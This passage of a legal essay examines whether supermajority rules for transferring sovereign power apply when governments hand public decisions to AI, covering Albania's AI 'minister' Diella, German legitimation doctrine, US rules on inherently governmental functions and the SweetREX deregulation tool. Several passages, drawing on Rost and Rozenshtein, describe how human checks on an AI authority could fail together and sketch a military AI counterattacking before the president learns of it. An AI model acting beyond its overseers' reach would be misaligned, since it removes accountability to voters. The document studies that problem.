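The Unified Patent Court hears disputes over European patents for the states that join it, and its rulings replace those of national courts. In March 2017 the Bundestag passed the law approving the agreement to create the court. Nobody voted against it, but only about 35 members were in the chamber. The Bundesrat approved the law unanimously.

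Ingve Stjerna, a German lawyer, filed a constitutional complaint, and in February 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled five to three that the approval was void. Although the agreement is separate from the EU's own treaties, the majority found it so closely tied to EU law that the rules for EU treaties applied. It also held that moving judicial power from German courts to a new one changed the Basic Law in substance. Approval therefore needed the votes of two-thirds of all members, which in 2017 meant more than 400.

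The court let an individual voter bring the case by interpreting the right to vote more broadly. If parliament transfers a power without the required majority, the voters' representatives lose it without authority and usually cannot take it back on their own. Voters may therefore insist on the correct procedure, even if the treaty's contents are harmless.

The Bundestag voted again in November 2020. About 570 of its 709 members supported the agreement, when 473 would have been enough, and the Bundesrat agreed in December. So the required majority had probably been available all along. The ruling changed who had to turn up and whether they knew that they were transferring a judicial power. It also delayed the project by several years. (Denmark had put the same court to a referendum in 2014.)

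### Why the trigger can matter more than the number

The Treaty of Lisbon is a good test because every member state had to ratify the same text. Ireland held two referendums, France amended its constitution, and Germany needed two-thirds in both chambers. Denmark has the highest threshold in the table, five-sixths, but its ratification was one of the easier ones because that threshold did not apply. Its justice ministry had concluded that Lisbon delegated no new powers within the meaning of section 20, and parliament approved the treaty by 90 votes to 25 without a referendum. The Danish Supreme Court upheld that approach in 2013, in the case discussed in *The Danish Lisbon Judgment*.

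In 2021, Poland approved an EU decision that financed the post-pandemic recovery fund. Some politicians in the governing camp wanted to use Article 90, but the government used the ordinary procedure. The lower house approved the decision with 290 votes in favour, 33 against and 133 abstentions. Article 90 would have required 304 votes, two-thirds of those taking part. Many of those who abstained supported the fund and could have voted for it if their votes had been needed, so the decision might still have passed under Article 90, but they would have had more bargaining power.

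Much therefore depends on who decides whether a transfer requires the larger majority. In Norway the parliamentary majority decides, subject to review by a court that gives it the benefit of reasonable doubt. Finland has no constitutional court, so a committee of parliament decides after hearing outside scholars. France lets 60 members of either chamber demand a ruling before ratification. This seems the better design for a rule that protects minorities, because they can invoke it in time.

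A broad trigger for supermajorities also has drawbacks. The three dissenting judges in the German patent case feared that governments unsure of the rule would seek two-thirds to be safe, which would give the opposition leverage over treaties that a simple majority is entitled to approve. Norway's judges worried about formalism for much the same reason. Germany's parliament could correct its error by voting again, because the complaint arrived before ratification. Norway, however, told its EEA partners in April 2018 that it had met its constitutional requirements for the energy package. The rules had been in force for four years when the Supreme Court decided which majority they had needed. If the court had found that they needed three-quarters, Norway would still have been bound to its partners by a consent that its own constitution did not permit.

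## Does using AI in government transfer sovereign power?

The special majorities in Norway, Denmark and Germany apply to transfers of power to an international body. It is less clear that anyone receives power when a government puts an AI system in charge of public decisions. Albania's Constitutional Court had to consider this question in 2026 because Prime Minister Edi Rama had named an AI system to his cabinet.

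### Albania's virtual minister

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that answered questions on the government's online services portal. That September, Rama presented it as minister for artificial intelligence and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". But the presidential decrees appointing Rama and the cabinet only made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister called Diella, according to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026).

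Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the court to annul these provisions. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry, given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor the law, and bypassed the rules for appointing ministers. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority, mainly because it found no ground on which it could hear the case. Its announcement, printed in Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026), explains why three possible grounds did not apply. The court can review general rules, but these provisions affected only the prime minister. It can settle disputes between branches of the state, but the 39 members were not a party to one. It can check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but Diella held no such office, whatever the decrees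 called it.

The full reasons followed on 9 November. The judges described Diella as a program without legal capacity, used as a tool for processing procurement data (Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026)). They said it is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, assets or legal liability of its own. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

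There is little sign that Diella has decided anything. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes an IT expert who knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August, Rama was still saying that Diella would "eventually" help evaluate tenders. On 17 November, eight days after the court published its reasons, the public broadcaster reported that "Minister Diella" had presented the government's new centralised procurement model (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (24 Orë, 2026) reports that Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, for the new system. The software may soon play a larger part in procurement than it did when the court ruled.

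In a separate lawsuit, Anila Bisha, the actor whose image and voice Diella uses, says she licensed them for one year for the portal's assistant and never agreed to play a minister. She is seeking €1 million from defendants including Rama, the Council of Ministers and AKSHI, the state agency that oversees the system. The administrative court scheduled a hearing for 23 February 2026 on whether to suspend the use of her image until it gives a final ruling. Prosecutors have meanwhile accused senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders. Neither case is about who exercises public power, but the second raises doubts about whether the project can keep corrupt officials away from tenders, since officials build and run the software.

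### The argument that nothing is transferred

The Albanian judges' view of Diella contains most of a general argument that using AI in government does not transfer sovereign power:

1. A state transfers a power only if someone receives it, and only a body with legal standing can do so.
2. AI systems have no legal standing.
3. An official remains responsible for whatever the system does.
4. The state can switch the system off.

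On this view, an AI system is a tool, and a ministry that adopts one gives away no more power than it would by buying a calculator. The claims about legal standing would be enough to show this. The points about the official and the off switch are meant to reassure anyone who still suspects that power has moved.

Constitutional clauses on transferring powers seem to be written for recipients with legal standing. Germany's Article 24 allows transfers to international organisations, and Denmark's section 20 allows them to international authorities. But permitting these transfers does not imply that a government may transfer its powers to recipients the clauses leave out. Walsh held in *Crotty* that the Irish organs of government could not transfer their powers at all unless the constitution expressly allowed it. On that reasoning, if a constitution does not mention AI, that counts against transferring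 powers to it. A transfer can also be dangerous without a new legal person to receive it, as when the German Enabling Act of 1933 moved law-making to a cabinet that was already part of the state.

Whether using AI transfers sovereign power probably shouldn't depend on whether AI systems have legal standing. They lack it now, but a legislature could confer it by statute, as it does for companies, without changing anything the systems do, and it would be odd if a transfer began on the day that statute took effect. The lack of standing also removes a safeguard. Because nobody can sue a program, any limit on its powers has to be enforced against someone else, whereas a member state can sue the EU's institutions themselves for exceeding the powers conferred on them.

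Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the Albanian court also held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. This is reasonable as a statement of law, but AI could still gain a power in practice that it cannot lawfully receive. Somebody ought to be able to check whether that has happened, and the court gave the 39 members no way to ask.

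An official who "remains responsible" for a decision may have made it or may only have to answer for it. If Diella one day ranked 4,000 bids a year, Rama would have to answer for the rankings but would probably have read none of them. Ministers already answer for thousands of decisions they never see, but they can ask the officials who made those decisions for their reasons and discipline any who had none. A minister who answers for an AI system needs some other way to find out what went wrong.

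The off switch proves the least. Under the Lisbon judgment, every transfer to the EU must in principle be revocable. If a revocable grant of power were not a transfer, Germany would have transferred nothing to the EU and would not need rules for doing so. (Whether a ministry could manage without a system it had used for ten years is a separate problem.)

### The chain of legitimation

Whether AI is comparable to a calculator depends on what the machine is doing. German constitutional lawyers have a test that applies to decisions rather than to the recipients of power. Because Article 20 of the Basic Law derives all state authority from the people, every exercise of that authority must be traceable to them through a chain of legitimation. Part of the chain consists of appointments. Voters elect the Bundestag, the Bundestag elects the chancellor, the chancellor chooses the ministers, and their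 ministries appoint officials. The rest consists of laws and instructions, since officials must apply the statutes parliament passes and obey a minister whom parliament can question.

In 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied this test to a state law in Schleswig-Holstein. The law gave conciliation boards, which included representatives of public employees, the final say on certain questions about how public offices were run. The boards were part of the government, so the law had not transferred power to an outside body. The court still found parts of the law unconstitutional, because people without a mandate traceable to the voters could determine official decisions.

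An AI system has no appointment of this kind, but an official with one may adopt the system's output, and that is enough as long as the official really decides. Software may follow laws and instructions better than people do. For example, a program that calculates pensions from a statutory formula applies it more exactly than a tired clerk. The link to laws and instructions weakens when a program relies on patterns it learned from old files, because the rule it applies may not appear in any statute or minister's instruction.

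Some scholars of AI also start from what the systems do. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, draw on early modern Protestant political thought. They regard allocating welfare or determining someone's legal status by algorithm as "acts of rule", and ask who authorised them, through what institutions and on what terms. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They call this a functional claim, which does not require the systems to be persons or conscious. That deals with the objection about legal standing, but their category is too broad for identifying transfers of sovereign power. It includes systems that screen job applicants and execute financial trades, which can have great influence without exercising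 the state's power to bind people.

A test based on who in fact decides also risks treating ordinary reliance on experts as a transfer of power. Finance ministers rarely reject their economists' forecasts, and courts usually accept a pathologist's finding on the cause of death. The Irish test avoids this problem because it excludes habits that are not legal obligations. It is more useful to ask whether the responsible person could reach a different result for their own reasons and knows enough to see when they should.

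### Five uses of AI, from drafting to command

The Irish cases suggest three questions about a particular AI system: whether its output is binding, as in *Crotty*; whether a court can refuse to give it effect, as in *Costello*; and whose good it serves, which was Henchy's concern in *Crotty*.

| Use of AI | Does its output bind? | Can a court refuse it effect? | Whose good does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
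| Drafting assistant for legislators | No, because members vote on the text | Yes, to the extent that it can review any law | That of the people the members represent, if the members do their job |
| Risk score that officials nearly always follow | Not in law, but perhaps in practice | Yes, if it can find out how the score came about | The agency's aims, as the designers understood them |
| Automatic tax assessment | Yes, unless the taxpayer objects in time | Yes, by checking it against the statute | The public's, as parliament defined it |
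| AI that sets policy within a budget | Yes, if its choices take effect without approval | Only if a choice breaks a legal limit | Whatever goal parliament or a ministry gave it |
| AI whose orders officials may not override | Yes | Only if the ban does not extend to judges | Possibly the public's, but officials could not act if it did not |

Using an AI assistant to draft legislation clearly does not transfer sovereign power. A first draft influences the debate, but lobbyists have long supplied first drafts, and voters can remove the legislators who adopt them.

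It is harder to say whether using a risk score in sentencing transfers sovereign power. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, when passing sentence. The court required warnings about the program's limitations and, in Rost's reading, allowed the score to inform a sentence but not to determine it. But the developer treated the method as a trade secret and the court could not compel disclosure, so a judge could reject a score but had no way to find out whether it deserved rejection.

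If benefit officials follow such a score in 98 cases out of 100, that alone proves little about who is making the decisions, because officials ought to follow a good score. The agency would learn more by putting 50 deliberately wrong scores into a trial set of files and counting how many the officials catch. If they catch 45, they are still making the decisions, but if they catch only two, the program is. An official who has to justify every departure from the score in writing, but never has to justify following it, is close to being under instruction to follow it. Even so, the Irish test would find no transfer without a legal duty to follow the score. The chain of legitimation is stricter, because an official's appointment can only legitimise decisions that the official actually makes.

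An automatic tax assessment binds the taxpayer without any official looking at it, but it may transfer less power than the risk score does. Parliament has already fixed the rates and allowances, so the program only applies them, and a court can redo the calculation. This would change if the program also had to judge whether a home office was "reasonably necessary", because that judgment involves a choice.

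Suppose parliament gives a housing AI €2 billion a year and tells it to reduce homelessness. The budget caps the AI's spending but hardly limits what it can decide. It could build flats in growing cities or pay rents in declining ones, put families ahead of single men, and change the criteria every month. This looks like what the Lisbon judgment calls a blanket authorisation, since members of parliament could not know even roughly what they were approving. The mandate also resembles the goal-based EU powers that worried Grimm.

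Parliaments do give this kind of freedom to independent bodies, most obviously central banks. But Germany amended the Basic Law in 1992 before it transferred monetary policy to a European central bank. Rost points out that central bankers also publish minutes, testify to legislators and can lose their jobs. If a ministry adopted the housing AI through an ordinary software contract, the AI would have much the same freedom with none of these controls. An ordinary statute with such a vague goal would probably not be enough to authorise it under the German tests either.

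An AI whose orders officials may not override would clearly be a transfer of sovereign power. In Ireland, giving judges a power to refuse unconstitutional orders would fix one defect, as it did in *Costello*, but ministers would still have lost the right to accept or reject the orders. The government would need a referendum, which could authorise the arrangement. In Germany, even two-thirds of both chambers probably could not authorise it, because the Bundestag could no longer hold anyone to account for the orders, and the eternity clause protects the principle that state authority comes from the people. If the AI also decided which subjects its orders could cover, it would have Kompetenz-Kompetenz, which no transfer may include.

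The objection would hold even if the results were good. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines domination as a capacity to interfere arbitrarily in people's lives. Citizens who cannot effectively contest a ruler's decisions are dominated even if the ruler treats them well.

### Does the power go to the vendor or the executive?

Power that officials lose may pass to the company that supplies the software rather than to the software itself. AKSHI first built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). A company that runs a model on its own servers can alter it, raise the price or forbid certain uses. If its terms forbid something a government wants to do, the company has something close to a veto, although no law has given it one. This also answers the objection that the transfer has no recipient,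 because a company has legal standing.

The vendor's influence depends on how it supplies the model. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) describes how the US Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that pressed them to accept new terms or resign. Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not refuse this use, because Llama is open source. Once a government can run its own copy of a model, the vendor's influence is mostly limited to the choices it made in training.

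Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the US Justice Department, thinks that using AI in government transfers power to the president. The American executive branch employs nearly three million people. No president can follow most of what they do, and civil servants can delay orders or quietly reinterpret them. Under the unitary executive theory, which Rozenshtein describes as now dominant in the US Supreme Court, the constitution gives the president control over the whole executive branch. AI could make that control practical. An administration could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and recommendation. This would give the president a position on matters such as wetlands permits and organic labels, in addition to the perhaps 30 issues a president has time for.

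In this account no power leaves the state, so rules about transfers to outside bodies do not help. Power shifts from the civil service to the president, and Congress and the courts find it harder to restrain the president. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require the executive to get congressional authorisation before deploying highly capable systems. But presidents can veto limits on their power, and Rozenshtein considers a constitutional amendment unrealistic.

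Diella fits this diagnosis fairly well. The 39 members complained that the decrees gave the prime minister a responsibility with no legal basis. If the software eventually evaluates bids, whoever directs it will influence who wins.

The diagnosis is less convincing when the model answers a question the president has never considered. Rozenshtein imagines aides keeping the model accurate by occasionally checking a few decisions with the president, but the rest are hard to describe as the president's own. In one of Rozenshtein's own scenarios, the program makes the decision even though the president holds the authority. A US military AI detects an intrusion into the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m., chooses a counterattack and disrupts foreign military networks within three minutes, and the president learns of it over breakfast.

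Whether an AI system transfers power, and to whom, depends on who can change its decisions. Suppose a system starts refusing far more claims for disability benefit. If the minister can bring refusals down again with an instruction, the minister still holds the power, but if the minister has to ask the supplier for a new version, some of it has passed to the supplier. If neither of them knows what would have to change, nobody whom voters could remove holds the power.

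### Where the comparison with the EU breaks down

An AI system that takes over public decisions still differs from the EU in ways that affect how well European rules fit. A member state that gives up its veto in the Council keeps a vote and can help outvote others. A ministry that gives decisions to an AI system gets no comparable vote, but it doesn't need one as long as the system follows the ministry's instructions, because the ministry does not share control with 26 other governments.

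AI systems also have nothing like the primacy that the European Court of Justice claims for EU law. If a minister's decision conflicts with an AI system's output, no court will rule that the output prevails unless a law has given it that status.

The checks on EU officials are designed for people. Rost lists several that apply to the European Commission: national experts review its detailed rules, the European Parliament can revoke powers delegated to the Commission, and courts can annul its acts. These checks work only if someone can understand what the Commission has done and judge the reasons it gives. Software is easier to check in one respect, because it can be tested on thousands of invented cases before it is used, while a commissioner can't be tested this way before being appointed.

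The EU also has an exit clause, Article 50, which obliges it to negotiate terms with a departing state and normally allows two years to do so. A ministry may be able to cancel a software contract much faster. But a supplier has no comparable duty to help it leave unless the contract includes one, so the ministry may have to find a replacement alone.

Rost thinks the comparison also assumes that rulers and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds, an assumption so familiar that political theorists have not examined it. Rost tests it by imagining a superintelligent authority that is confined to one domain and subject to human override and regular reauthorisation. This authority has structural failures on four of six standards. Better institutions might address two of them, by keeping the authority within its domain and limiting the damage if it fails. Rost argues that the other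 two need new political theory, because citizens could not follow the authority's reasons or effectively contest its decisions.

People might not be able to follow a superintelligent system's reasoning even with full access to the system. The problem in *Loomis* was different, because COMPAS was a simple statistical model that outsiders could have understood if its developer had not kept it secret.

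Rost also argues that the usual checks would all weaken at once if an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, because each check depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance for themselves. A central bank, by contrast, can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to legislators, who can look at the inflation figures and decline to reappoint its head.

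Some of this is true by definition, since Rost defines a "radical" gap in ability as one where overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the usual controls to work. The point about checks failing together is more informative, because it gives a reason to doubt that adding another committee or audit would help. Rost considers only a single system, however, and acknowledges that several systems checking one another might change the analysis.

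Rost's imagined authority would formally satisfy much of the Lisbon judgment. Its domain is limited, it has no right to extend its own powers, and human institutions can dissolve it. German law assumes that a parliament with the right to limit or withdraw powers can tell when to use it. This is reasonable for the EU because members of the Bundestag can read a directive, question the minister who voted for it and disagree. If they could not follow an AI system's reasoning, they would still have the legal right to withdraw it but very little basis for deciding whether to do so.

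## Functions that only public officials may perform

Governments often hand over public power by contract but rarely by treaty. They hire companies to run prisons, guard embassies and collect debts, though many legal systems reserve some of this work for officials. AI also tends to enter government through contracts, so these domestic rules may fit it better than rules about transfers to international bodies.

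### What US law reserves for federal employees

US law calls work reserved for public officials "inherently governmental functions." The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 defines them as functions "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them. This definition is close to circular, since it reserves a function for employees if employees have to perform it. To make it usable, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP, 2011) issued Policy Letter 11-01, which bars contractors from performing any function that meets either of two tests.

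Under one test, only public officials may perform functions that are by nature exercises of sovereign power, however little discretion they involve. These include arresting people, sentencing them to prison and representing the country at an international body.

The other test, which concerns discretion, reserves a function for public officials if the person performing it commits the government to one course of action when others were open. The function is not reserved if existing policies set a range of acceptable decisions and officials meaningfully oversee the choice. For example, a contractor may sell surplus government property at prices within a range the agency has set, but may not decide what to sell.

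A contractor can also take over a decision without formally making it. The letter therefore bars work so extensive, or so close to the agency's final product, that it effectively preempts the officials' decision. The agency needs enough trained staff to evaluate the work independently, and it must consider whether time pressure would make their approval a formality. Its final action must reflect "the independent conclusions of agency officials and not those of contractors".

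OFPP also listed 24 examples of reserved functions, including combat, controlling prosecutions, hiring federal employees, awarding contracts and determining agency policy. A second list covers work "closely associated" with these functions, such as evaluating bids or helping to develop regulations. Contractors may do this work, but the agency must first give special consideration to using its own employees and must supervise any contractors more closely. About 30,000 people sent a form letter asking OFPP to reserve this work too, but OFPP kept the narrower definition. The division is odd in places, since drafting testimony to Congress is reserved but helping to draft a regulation is not, even though only the regulation binds the public.

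The letter expressly creates no legal rights, so nobody can sue to enforce it, and in practice agencies mostly monitor their own compliance. Even a court ruling that a function is inherently governmental under a constitutional test would not necessarily stop the executive from contracting it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement* (2014).

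### The procurement rules since 2025

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchasing, also contains the ban. In 2025 the Trump administration began rewriting the FAR, starting with model text that nearly every agency adopted. *FAR Overhaul*, the new version of the relevant part, keeps the rule that contracts "must not be used to perform inherently governmental functions". It still requires an official to state in writing, before the agency invites bids, that none of the work is inherently governmental. That assessment must emphasise how far the contract would restrict officials' discretion, responsibility or accountability.

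The line-by-line comparison in Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025) shows that most of the edits to this ban only simplify the language. One edit that matters for rulemaking shortens an example of setting agency policy. The old text listed "determining the content and application of regulations", while the new text mentions only their application. The list is not exhaustive, so the change does not let contractors decide what regulations contain, but it removes the words a lawyer would have cited first. The FAR's list still omits combat, which OFPP added to its own list in 2011.

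The administration proposed permanent rules in June 2026. They would move the ban into the part of the FAR on service contracts, which the drafters called "a logical home for this service-specific requirement" (Wiley, *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, 2026). The president's Office of Management and Budget says the proposals also include a public review of the rules at least every four years to stop the FAR from growing (OMB, 2026). Congress wrote the FAIR Act's definition, but the executive can rewrite the lists and procedures that give it most of its effect.

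### How well the ban has held

The rule that only public officials may perform inherently governmental functions has a mixed record of limiting ordinary outsourcing. In 2009 the White House warned in a memorandum that the line between these functions and work that can be outsourced had blurred, and that contractors might already be performing functions reserved for officials.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had found the same kind of problem. In 2007 it reviewed 117 statements of work from the Department of Homeland Security, and more than half called for services that closely supported inherently governmental functions, such as developing policy. In the nine cases GAO examined closely, officials generally had not assessed the risk that contractors would influence the government's decisions. In 2008 GAO reported that contractors made up 42%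 of the contract specialists at an Army contracting office and cost up to about 27% more than the government employees doing similar work. In 2020 it still found gaps in how Homeland Security planned its oversight.

These audits don't show how common breaches are, because auditors choose cases where they suspect trouble. Most of the work they describe was also borderline rather than clearly prohibited. But the audits suggest how the ban fails. An agency short of staff hires contractors to help, and after some years its own employees still sign every decision but can no longer tell whether the contractors' advice is good.

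OFPP tried to prevent this with another category, the "critical function", which an agency needs in order to control its mission. Contractors may perform critical functions, but the agency must keep enough expertise to manage them and to carry on if a contractor defaults. This requirement may be the most useful part of the letter for AI. If losing its AI supplier would leave an agency unable to process benefit claims for a month, the agency would fail that standard, even if an employee approved every claim.

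### Private nondelegation, from coal to telephone bills

The US Constitution also bars Congress from giving private parties the power to regulate others, a rule known as the private nondelegation doctrine. In the leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), Congress had let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with unions representing more than half of the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the companies setting the hours could have interests opposed to those of the companies bound by them.

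Congress soon passed a new law that let coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers were subordinate to the commission. Private parties may therefore help regulate an industry as long as a public body makes the final decisions.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how little the public body may have to do. Telephone carriers pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service in poor and rural areas, among other things. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs and the carriers' revenue, which determine how much each carrier owes. It sends these estimates to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which can revise them. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, its rules treat the estimates as approved.

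The challengers argued that this was a rubber stamp, but the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement six to three. The majority reasoned that the company was subordinate because the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and makes the rules it must follow. In a concurrence, Justice Jackson doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine should exist as a separate doctrine.

The ruling is reasonable for a company that mostly does arithmetic under detailed rules, but it would be a weak safeguard against AI. An agency that adopts an AI system writes its instructions, pays for it and can reject its output, so almost any system would count as subordinate. The German Constitutional Court's rule for EU bridging clauses is stricter, because it does not treat parliament's silence as approval.

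### Reservations in Israel, Finland and Germany

In 2004 Israel's parliament authorised a privately run prison. The law would have let the company's staff search prisoners, use force against them and hold them in isolation for short periods. In November 2009, before any prisoners arrived, the Supreme Court struck the law down by eight votes to one.

Dorit Beinisch, the court's president, reasoned that the state may lawfully take away a prisoner's liberty, but only for public purposes. In her view, putting a profit-seeking company in charge further violates that liberty, whatever the conditions inside. It also violates the prisoner's dignity by making their imprisonment a way for someone else to earn money. The majority did not find that the company would treat prisoners badly, but the court decided that saving money could not justify this harm. Edmond Levy, dissenting, thought the court should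 have waited to see how the prison worked in practice.

Levy's objection has some merit, because a prisoner might well prefer a clean cell in a private prison to a crowded one in a public prison. But a guard's decision to use force is hard to review afterwards, which is a good reason to care about the interests of the guard's employer. This concern would apply to an AI system in a prison if its supplier earned more by keeping costs down. It would not apply to software that the prison service wrote itself, although a prisoner might find it degrading if no person made decisions about them. The court had no reason to consider that, since the company would have employed human guards.

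Section 124 of Finland's constitution allows parliament to give an administrative task to someone other than a public authority if this is necessary for doing the task properly and does not endanger basic rights, legal remedies or good governance. But only public authorities may perform tasks that involve "significant exercise of public powers". Finnish lawyers usually give the independent use of force as an example.

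Article 33(4) of the German Basic Law requires that the regular exercise of sovereign authority be entrusted "as a rule" to public servants who have a relationship of service and loyalty under public law. The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, and in 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court let employees of a publicly owned company restrain patients in a secure psychiatric hospital in Hesse. The court required a reason specific to the task. Saving money would not have been enough on its own, because it could justify privatising almost anything.

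Unlike the American ban on contracting out, these rules bind the legislature. The FAR, for example, bars contractors from collecting taxes "unless authorized by statute", so Congress can assign the work to private debt collectors by passing an ordinary law. In Israel, by contrast, the court annulled an ordinary law that parliament had passed.

### Has everything already been contracted out?

A sceptic could object that no function is inherently governmental, because states have contracted out almost all of their functions. French kings sold the right to collect taxes. Governments licensed privateers to attack enemy ships and hired mercenaries. Britain has had privately run prisons since the 1990s, though Israel's Supreme Court did not allow one.

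This history refutes the claim that some functions are governmental by nature, in every place and period. But a state may still have good reason to reserve them for public officials. France abolished tax farming during the Revolution, and the main European powers renounced privateering in 1856.

The better case for reserving a function rests on accountability, not on the function's essence. If a decision can take away someone's liberty or income, voters need to be able to find out who made it and remove that person or the minister responsible. Contracting out can preserve this accountability when the contractor only carries out the decision. For example, private guards who transport a prisoner on a judge's order have not taken over the judge's power. The objection applies more strongly to a long list of forbidden tasks than to a rule that an accountable official must actually make certain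 decisions, although the GAO audits suggest that such a rule is harder to enforce.

### Software is neither an employee nor a contractor

The US rule assumes that either an employee or a contractor does the work. Suppose a federal caseworker runs a program that decides whether to cancel a company's licence. Approving licensing actions is on the list of functions reserved for federal employees, and no contractor has approved anything. But if the caseworker only started the program, it is not clear that a federal employee approved the action either.

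The FAIR Act's definition suggests that having an employee click a button is not enough, because it requires employees to perform the function. The ban in the FAR is narrower. It applies to "all contracts for services", and an agency that licenses a model for its own staff may class the model as a commercial product rather than a service. That distinction is already strained, since suppliers sell many models as online services. Moving the ban into the part on service contracts would make it easier to argue that the ban covers only those contracts.

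The other doctrines leave similar gaps. In Finland, a public authority that runs its own software has not given the task to anyone outside. Germany's Article 33(4) applies more readily, because a program cannot have a relationship of loyalty with the state. But a German agency could reply that the official in charge of the program has one.

OFPP could close much of the gap by applying Policy Letter 11-01's tests for contractors to software as well. The question would then be whether officials could still reach independent conclusions after receiving an AI system's output.

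### SweetREX and the repeal of regulations

The US government has already used AI for work close to the functions that only public officials may perform. *FAR from the APA*, an essay by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, describes one case. The Department of Government Efficiency used SweetREX, an AI tool that an economics undergraduate created to cut regulations, to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations, and reportedly to write all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The administration's goal was to eliminate half of all federal rules within a year. Housing department staff had to presume the tool's recommendations were correct and justify any disagreement in writing.

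Under Policy Letter 11-01, deciding what a regulation contains is an inherently governmental function, while supporting its development is only closely associated with one. A contractor could therefore have drafted these repeals, if officials gave specific policy direction and made the decisions themselves. By the same standard, the presumption that the AI-written drafts were right is a more serious problem than the use of AI to write them. The presumption comes close to an instruction to agree, much like a risk score that officials must justify departing from but not following.

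A repeal is the official's own decision only if the official does most of what a careful person would do without the tool. Suppose SweetREX recommends deleting a rule that makes landlords in a subsidy programme inspect for lead paint. The official needs to read the rule and the statute behind it, find out why the department adopted it, and consider keeping or narrowing it. Accepting the recommendation should take as much justification as rejecting it. For most repeals, the agency must also publish a proposal and consider public comments, so the official must be willing to change course if a comment shows that the recommendation was based on a misreading of the statute.

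At an hour per section, which is probably too little for anything contentious, considering a thousand sections would take one person 25 forty-hour weeks, or thirteen people about two weeks of full-time work. An agency that allows much less time cannot plausibly claim that its officials considered each section, and under OFPP's guidance it would have to ask whether the deadline had made their approval a formality.

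Goodwin and Salem are more concerned about what the model learned in training. The Administrative Procedure Act, the US statute on how agencies make rules, forbids agencies from relying on factors Congress did not intend them to consider. SweetREX runs mainly on Google's Gemini, and a commercial model may have learned prejudices from internet forums that affect its recommendations without the agency's knowledge. Agencies usually buy commercial software on standard terms, which give them little power to demand information about training. Goodwin and Salem therefore want agencies to use the slower procedure for negotiated contracts when they buy AI for rulemaking.

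Negotiated terms would help, particularly if they let agencies audit the model. But officials would learn very little about one recommendation from disclosed training data, because nobody can trace advice on lead paint back through billions of web pages. Courts review human officials' decisions by looking at the agency's process and stated reasons, and Goodwin and Salem acknowledge that courts don't examine those officials' minds either. The more immediate danger is that the same model could also write the reasons, so a fluent justification might survive in court even though no official ever held the view it expresses.

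### What memorandum M-25-21 requires

According to *United States* (Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, 2026), no federal statute gives an explicit legal basis for AI in public administration, so the main rules come from memoranda that bind the executive branch. The most important is OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which does not mention inherently governmental functions. Officials keep their existing responsibilities under other laws and policies, so the ban on contracting out those functions still applies, but M-25-21 does not extend it to software.

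The memorandum's safeguards depend instead on the "principal basis" test for high-impact AI. A use can be high-impact even with human oversight. The memorandum presumes that many uses are high-impact, including decisions on benefits, policing and federal hiring, but it does not list rulemaking. SweetREX might still meet the general definition, which covers effects on access to housing. Treating its recommendations as presumptively correct is good evidence that they were a principal basis for the decisions, though an agency could argue that the official who signed the repeal relied on their own judgement.

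If the tool did qualify, the housing department would have to test it in advance, have someone outside the project review an impact assessment, train the staff who use it and provide "suitable" human oversight. It could avoid some of these requirements by running a small pilot or obtaining a waiver from its chief AI officer. The duty to offer human review and appeals would help a family that lost its housing benefit, but it would work poorly for the repeal of a regulation, which affects thousands of people without being addressed to any of them.

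These requirements mostly concern how well an agency uses AI. An agency could meet all of them with an accurate, well-tested system that made a decision OFPP would not let a contractor make. M-25-21 comes closest to the older principle when it lists, among the factors that can create risk, using AI where people reasonably expect a human to be "primarily responsible for a decision or action". An agency that finds this factor has to manage the risk, but the memorandum does not reserve the decision for an official.

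## Legal bars on fully automated discretionary decisions

Unlike the American rules on inherently governmental functions, the laws of several other countries deal directly with automated decisions. Many of these laws let a computer apply a rule but restrict its use for decisions that require discretion.

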